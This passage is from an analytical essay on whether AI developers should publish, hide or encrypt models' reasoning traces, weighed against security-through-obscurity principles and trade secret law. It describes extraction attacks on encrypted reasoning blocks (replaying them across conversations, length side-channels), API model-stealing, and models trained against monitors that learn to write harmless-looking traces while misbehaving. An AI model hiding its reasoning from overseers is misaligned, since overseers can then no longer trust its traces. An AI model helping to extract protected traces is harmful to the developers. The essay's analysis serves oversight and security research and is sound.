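The other argument is that if the public could read traces, an embarrassing one might become news, and the company would be tempted to train its models to write nicer ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry brief with the same title as the 2025 paper, gives this reason for not recommending that developers publish traces. It argues that developers should be free of outside pressure to "sanitize" them.

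There is good evidence that such training would be harmful. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that models rewarded both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor can learn to write harmless-looking traces while they continue to misbehave. Such traces would be useless for oversight even if users could read them.

It is less certain that publishing the traces would lead to such training, since Anthropic left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published traces unpolished. Hiding the traces doesn't guarantee that developers will avoid it, either. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several occasions on which Anthropic did so by mistake, because of inadequate checks rather than public pressure. Hiding the traces also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that training has changed them.

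Both sides assume that models will keep writing down their reasoning. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The more reasoning a model does without writing it down, the less anyone inside or outside the company can learn from the trace.

A company could also show traces to independent assessors without publishing them. This would expose fewer traces to copiers and put less pressure on the company to make them presentable, but users still could not check their own data. It would work only if the assessors saw enough to reach their own conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, called in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

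## Whether hiding traces is security through obscurity

Keeping traces secret puts users and outside reviewers at these disadvantages. They would have more reason to object if the secrecy were only security through obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only as long as outsiders don't know how a system works. That criticism doesn't apply to the encryption, applies partly to the rules companies used for accepting encrypted blocks, and is irrelevant when a company sells answers but withholds the reasoning behind them.

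### Keeping a secret and hiding a design

All security involves secrets, so calling a system "security through obscurity" must be an objection to the kind of secret it relies on. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six rules for military ciphers. The second rule is that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, puts the modern version this way: security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

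In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon likewise assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He answered the objection that enemies often don't know it by calling the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run, because designers must expect others to discover their system eventually.

He also argued that an unknown design adds less protection than it seems to, because the enemy can treat the choice of cipher as one more part of the key. Suppose the key is 128 random bits and the cipher could be any of three. The enemy's uncertainty is then

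128 + log₂ 3 ≈ 129.6 bits

so hiding the design is worth less than making the key two bits longer. The computer scientist Ed Felten adds a practical point in a comment on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from a security research center at Purdue University. The odds of guessing a random key can be calculated exactly, but nobody can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess a design.

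Keys are also easier to replace than designs. Petitcolas draws a general rule from Kerckhoffs that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to change. A design is a poor secret by this standard because many engineers know it, customers can work out parts of it by testing, and changing it means rebuilding software.

MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a widely used catalog of software weaknesses, describes reliance on obscurity as a fault in which knowing a mechanism's "algorithms or key data" is enough to defeat it. Taken literally, "key data" could include cipher keys, which would make all encryption obscurity. If we exclude keys, as Kerckhoffs did, we can test a system by asking whether it would still protect what it should if everything else about it were public.

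### Applying the test to hidden traces

Encrypting a trace passes the test. The companies had not published their schemes, but *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* suggests that this secrecy made little difference. Green worked out roughly how the blocks were built and guessed that OpenAI's followed a published standard, yet he could not read or change the encrypted text. There is no public sign that anyone who recovered traces in 2026 broke the encryption or obtained a key. The schemes may have fit Kerckhoffs's third rule less well, because it requires keys that are easy to change, and a key shared by every customer is hard to change.

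The rules for accepting blocks failed the test. In July 2026, people didn't need the key to read a block if they knew that a company's servers would accept it in another conversation and that a cheap model would write out its contents. But this was only partly security through obscurity. Anthropic had openly advertised some of the portability, and the models' refusals gave some protection even against people who knew about the portability. The companies also don't seem to have been hiding a weakness they recognized, since neither had accepted Green's report as a security flaw.

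Bellovin and Bush warned in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (2002) that hiding vulnerabilities makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. The events of 2026 support the first claim. The companies repaired the flaw within weeks of receiving a full demonstration, and outsiders at Xint found the route through compaction that OpenAI's repair had missed. The second claim is harder to judge because disclosure can also help attackers. The earliest activity that OpenAI linked to the July campaign came about a month after Green's post.

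Publishing a design also has an advantage. In a 1975 passage quoted in *Friday Star Wars*, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that if protection depends on keys, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Binding moves the companies closer to a design they can publish. Anthropic now tells developers which changes to a conversation will invalidate its reasoning, and a copier who reads that rule still can't open the block in another conversation.

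Withholding a trace while selling the answer is a different situation, because the company deliberately gives the customer something it computed from the secret. Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy shows why this must reveal something. A cipher is perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted text tells the enemy nothing new about the message:

P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

The equivalent for a hidden trace would be

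P(trace | question, answer, summary) = P(trace | question)

A company can make its summaries vaguer, but it can't sell useful answers that reveal nothing about how to reach them. A copier whose own model often gets the pencil problem wrong might think, before seeing the answer, that the trace quite likely ends at 13. The answer, 17, makes that very unlikely, and makes a trace that checks 18 to 21 more likely. The equation could hold for such a copier only if the answer had no connection with the reasoning, and then the answer wouldn't be worth buying.

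### An earlier leak through ordinary replies

AI companies had already seen ordinary API replies reveal information the companies meant to withhold. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret for competitive and safety reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could use API replies to work out a model's width, which is one measure of its size. The width, h, is how many numbers the model uses to represent its internal state at each step.

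At each step, a final layer turns those h numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × state

W is a table of parameters with one row for each token and h columns, where h is the model's width. A typical model might have a width of a few thousand and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Because every list of scores comes from only h numbers, the lists can vary in at most h independent directions, however many a customer collects. Counting those directions gives the width. When the researchers tried this on an open model with a width of 2,048, the count rose with each new list and stopped at 2,048. The same lists reveal W itself, up to a mathematical transformation.

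Commercial APIs did not return scores for every token, but one option gave the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and another let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both options had legitimate uses, but customers could combine them to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish them.

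OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out. As with hiding traces, the possible fixes also affected honest customers. Removing the option to adjust tokens would have hurt developers who used it to control a model's output, and adding noise to the scores could have made the models less useful. A milder fix was to forbid adjusting tokens and getting scores in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Another group had found the same weakness independently, so keeping it secret probably wouldn't have protected the companies for long.

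Carlini and colleagues concluded that small design decisions can affect the security of a whole system, and the portable reasoning blocks are a good example. The consequences were more serious in 2026 because a copier can train on a recovered trace immediately, whereas Carlini's team saw no immediate practical use for the single layer they had recovered and no obvious way to recover the rest of the model. But the scores determine a model's width exactly, while answers and summaries give a copier only a substitute for the trace.

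### The limit that encryption cannot remove

Better rules for accepting blocks still leave a more basic problem. Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model itself withstands every attempt to extract it. Their argument runs:

1. A model has to read its earlier reasoning in order to use it.
2. Someone might be able to get a model to repeat whatever it reads.
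3. So secrecy depends on how the model behaves, and encryption alone cannot guarantee it.

A model almost certainly has to read its reasoning when the reasoning is in words. A company can make the model read each trace less often by deleting it after the model has answered, but the model still reads the trace while writing that answer.

Keeping traces on the company's servers doesn't avoid the problem either. It can stop replay, but the customer can still ask for the reasoning in the original conversation, where the model can read the trace. Panfilov and colleagues write that server-side storage "fundamentally precludes replay and extraction attacks", which conflicts with their own argument.

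It is less certain that someone might get a model to repeat what it reads. After OpenAI's autumn changes, automated attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, and some future model may resist every attempt. But nobody can prove that current models will, because a refusal has no equivalent of a key, and nobody can calculate the odds that someone will find wording that defeats it.

In this respect, refusals are more like obscurity than encryption. They aren't purely obscurity, because publishing how a company trained its model to refuse would not necessarily reveal which requests get through. According to the CERIAS post, most software is similar, since it contains flaws that do no harm until someone finds them.

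Secrecy also depends on output filters, which may catch a trace that the model reveals, though they make mistakes too.

Some information can leak even if the model never repeats anything. Green ran a test where the amount of hidden reasoning depended on a secret, and tried to recover an eight-bit number from the length of the reasoning, using ten trials for each bit. Better encryption doesn't prevent this. The best remedy he could offer was for models to decide whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but he noted that this decision often requires reasoning.

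The danger here is to short secrets such as passwords. A trace of 6,000 tokens is about 200,000 bits long, so recovering one at ten trials per bit would take two million requests. Compressing the text would lower that number, but nowhere near enough to make collecting traces in bulk practical.

### The comparison with films

Film studios have a similar problem. The film on a DVD is encrypted, but the viewer's player has to decrypt it, so the viewer has both the film and a machine that can decrypt it. In 1999, programmers released software that decrypted DVDs, and the studios couldn't replace the players they had already licensed. Even if the encryption had not been broken, someone could still have recorded the screen with a camera.

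AI companies are in a stronger position than film studios because they decrypt traces on their own servers. They can change the rules for every customer at once, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. They can also withhold the trace entirely, since a customer can use an answer without it, whereas a viewer has to see the film to enjoy it. But the companies are worse off in one way, because a DVD player runs a fixed program, while a language model takes instructions in ordinary language from the person who is not supposed to see the trace.

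A single leak can largely defeat a film's protection, because one good copy can supply everyone who wants it. Copying a model's capabilities takes thousands of reasoning traces, so protection that stops most attempts is much more useful for traces than for films.

### What a weak barrier is worth

The CERIAS post's author helped popularize the phrase "no security through obscurity" in 1990 and 1991, but came to think that people were misusing it. The post argues that secrecy provides some security because it makes an attacker work harder and may force the attacker to probe the system, which gives the defender a chance to notice. MITRE likewise accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth" (several layers of protection), but considers it a significant risk when it is the main protection.

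Both benefits apply to hidden traces. A copier who only wants answers can look much like an ordinary customer, while one who wants the reasoning has to make unusual requests. For example, Anthropic noticed the company that tried over 12,000 extraction techniques on Claude. But the response can be slow. OpenAI took almost four weeks from the first activity to fully disrupt the July campaign.

A barrier can also be useful if it delays a copier for long enough. The military messages Kerckhoffs had in mind lost most of their value within hours, so a cipher that resisted attack for a few days could be good enough. Traces also lose value, though more slowly, as rivals improve and free models catch up. If a company's newest traces would give a rival an advantage for only six months, a barrier that holds for six months provides most of the protection the company needs.

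The length of the delay is hard to predict when customers hold the encrypted blocks, because anyone trying to copy the model can save them until someone finds a flaw, which could take a week or a year.

### Trade secrets

Even imperfect secrecy may also have a legal benefit. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that copyright and patents offer little protection against distillation in the United States, because an AI system can't be the author of its output and training on that output does not by itself copy a patented method. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law offers limited protection.

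Trade secret law requires the owner to have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, so Sokhansanj doubts that collecting them, even on a huge scale, counts as taking a trade secret. He thinks the case would be different if copiers could obtain full reasoning traces that the company had not made public. He saw no evidence of this in July 2026, but the disclosures of August and September provided some.

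This gives companies a reason to hide traces even if some leak. A company that published its traces could hardly claim them as trade secrets. One that encrypts them and trains its models to refuse disclosure has a much better case, because its efforts to keep them secret only have to be reasonable. A defendant could still point out that the servers accepted blocks from other people's accounts, and that Anthropic saw no security implications when Green reported this in May.

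The cases Sokhansanj discusses don't settle the question. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes that anyone could look up online. This suggests that collecting public information in bulk can sometimes be unlawful, but the case also involved a private database and alleged copying of software code. A more recent suit, which claimed that jailbreaking an AI model took trade secrets, settled before a court decided the merits.

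Even a successful trade secret claim over recovered traces would probably not cover trace inversion, because the copier makes the substitute traces from answers and summaries that the company sold. Like binding, trade secret law would then protect the original traces but not prevent imitations of them.

Sokhansanj finds the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate the act. The test is whether someone reached information that was off limits to them, and using false accounts to get around a ban might qualify. Hidden reasoning also seems more clearly off limits than ordinary answers, so replaying blocks might qualify even from a genuine account, though Sokhansanj does not address this.

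Sokhansanj would rather have the law target fraudulent access than give companies something like ownership of their models' output, because such rights could also stop legitimate developers from building open models. Either approach is harder to use against a company in China than against one in the United States. He mentions sanctions as an option against Chinese companies, but expects them to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.
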